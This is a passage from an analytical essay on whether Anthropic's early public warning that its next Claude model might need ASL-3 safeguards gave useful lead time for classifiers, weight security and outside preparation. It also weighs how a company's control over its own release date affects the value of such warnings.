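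The public could do less with the warning than Anthropic could. In *Time to Welcome Claude 3.7*, Zvi Mowshowitz summed up the system card as good news for now, with models "rapidly approaching the danger zone". The summary is fair but would not help a government office decide how many people to hire or by when. The American and British institutes tested Opus 4 before its release, but they had also tested the previous two Claude models, so they would probably have tested it without the warning.

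### Did the warning change what Anthropic did?

After February, Anthropic committed its next top model to ASL-3 in advance, ran the bug bounty and, as it wrote in March, invested more in security.

It is harder to say what caused these steps. The February tests prompted both the public warning and at least some of the extra effort. In the same passage as the warning, Anthropic wrote that it was already speeding up work on classifiers and monitoring because of what it had seen. It could have taken all of these steps in response to its test results without publishing a warning about the next model.

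Publishing the warning may still have helped protect the work on safeguards. Once Anthropic had said publicly that its next model might need ASL-3, releasing that model under ASL-2 would have invited awkward questions, so managers would have found it harder to move people off the safeguards when other work became urgent. This is plausible, but Anthropic has not described any such effect.

Anthropic would probably have done much of the work anyway, since its policy required the safeguards and it had begun building them the year before. It also had a reason to improve its security that did not depend on biology. Under the policy, it aimed to meet the ASL-3 Security Standard, or come close, by the time its models could do a wide range of software tasks that take two to eight hours.

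The best evidence that the warning gave usable lead time is Anthropic's decision to use ASL-3 for its next top model before tests showed whether the model needed it. If Anthropic had waited for the tests of Opus 4, it might have learned only in late April or May that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3, with the last part of the work still to do. More testing would not have resolved the uncertainty quickly, since the company was still unsure about the model nine months after its release.

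But the decision to prepare followed naturally from the policy, which required a company that expected to fail the test for ASL-2 to apply ASL-3 if it did fail. The February results made that expectation much stronger, though a cautious company might have prepared even without them.

The results and the warning together probably led Anthropic to finish sooner than it otherwise would have, by weeks rather than months. They may also have improved the safeguards, since a fixed goal gave the team a reason to run the bug bounty before the launch. Both effects would be much easier to judge if we knew when Anthropic decided to use ASL-3 and which of the more than 100 security controls were already working on 24 February.

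### Why did security have an earlier deadline?

Anthropic needed its classifiers mainly for the release, because the public could not use the model before then. It needed to protect the weights much earlier, because a thief can steal a model as soon as it exists.

The policy reflects this by setting conditions under which Anthropic may "deploy or store" a model. Read literally, that wording required Anthropic to have the ASL-3 safeguards, or equally good interim measures, once it could not clear Opus 4, even while the model was only stored on its servers. The lead time for security was therefore the shorter one, probably between five days and eight weeks.

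In the invented example, suppose the company first fails to clear a version of its model 30 days before the release. It then has only 57 days from the warning to secure the weights. If the security work takes 80 days, like the rest, the release is on time, but the weights spend 23 days under weaker protection than they should have. Outsiders who looked only at the release date would think everything had gone to plan.

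Versions of a model that exist before release can also be more dangerous if stolen than the released version. Anthropic needed several helpful-only snapshots of Opus 4 for testing, and someone who stole one would not have to get past the model's refusals. Anthropic also couldn't take back a stolen copy the way it can repair a classifier after someone finds a jailbreak.

We don't know whether the ASL-3 security controls were in place by then. Anthropic announced them with the release and has not said when it found that it could not clear Opus 4. If it found this out before 14 May, the older and broader rule about insiders applied to the stored weights for some time. If it found out later, it had at most eight days to make the decision and launch the model.

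Strictly speaking, protection against misuse was also due before the release date, because the policy's Deployment Standards cover use by employees, and Anthropic's staff used Opus 4 for ordinary work before the launch. This matters less, because the company knows who its employees are, and the safeguards are mainly meant to stop strangers with basic scientific training from building a weapon.

### Could Anthropic choose its own deadline?

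Anthropic both issued the warning and chose the release date, so it could change the lead time L, which the simple model treats as fixed. If the safeguards had been late, it could have lengthened the lead time by delaying Opus 4 until June. Having the safeguards ready on release day is therefore only weak evidence that the warning came early enough.

Anthropic did not announce a planned date for Opus 4 in February, so outsiders can't tell whether it delayed the release until the safeguards were ready. There is no sign of a long wait in the training data dates. Opus 4's data ended in March, 52 to 82 days before its release, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ended in November, at least 86 days before its release. The comparison is rough, since Anthropic may have worked faster the second time and reportedly held back Claude 3.7 Sonnet for ten days.

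Anthropic's control over the release date also affects who gains from a warning. If Anthropic always followed its policy, it would lose time and money by starting the safeguards late, but it would not endanger the public, because it would not release the model until they were ready. In that case, the days the warning saved mostly benefited Anthropic commercially. Anthropic came close to saying this in March, when it wrote that planning its tests in advance and committing to thresholds "helps us move faster, not slower".

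The public gains more from an early warning if the company might not follow its policy under pressure. Holding back a finished model is expensive, and the people who have to do it can also rewrite the rules. Anthropic changed its rule about insiders in the last days before the release, whatever its reason. Preparing early reduces the temptation to weaken the rules, because the company gains less by doing so when the safeguards are nearly finished. This is probably the main way the warning, or the test results behind it, made the public safer.

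A warning is more useful to outsiders if the company can't shorten the lead time afterwards. In February, Anthropic could have named an earliest release date for its next model, or promised to give notice when it first had a version for which it could not rule out the need for ASL-3 safeguards. Other companies and governments would then have known how long they had to prepare.
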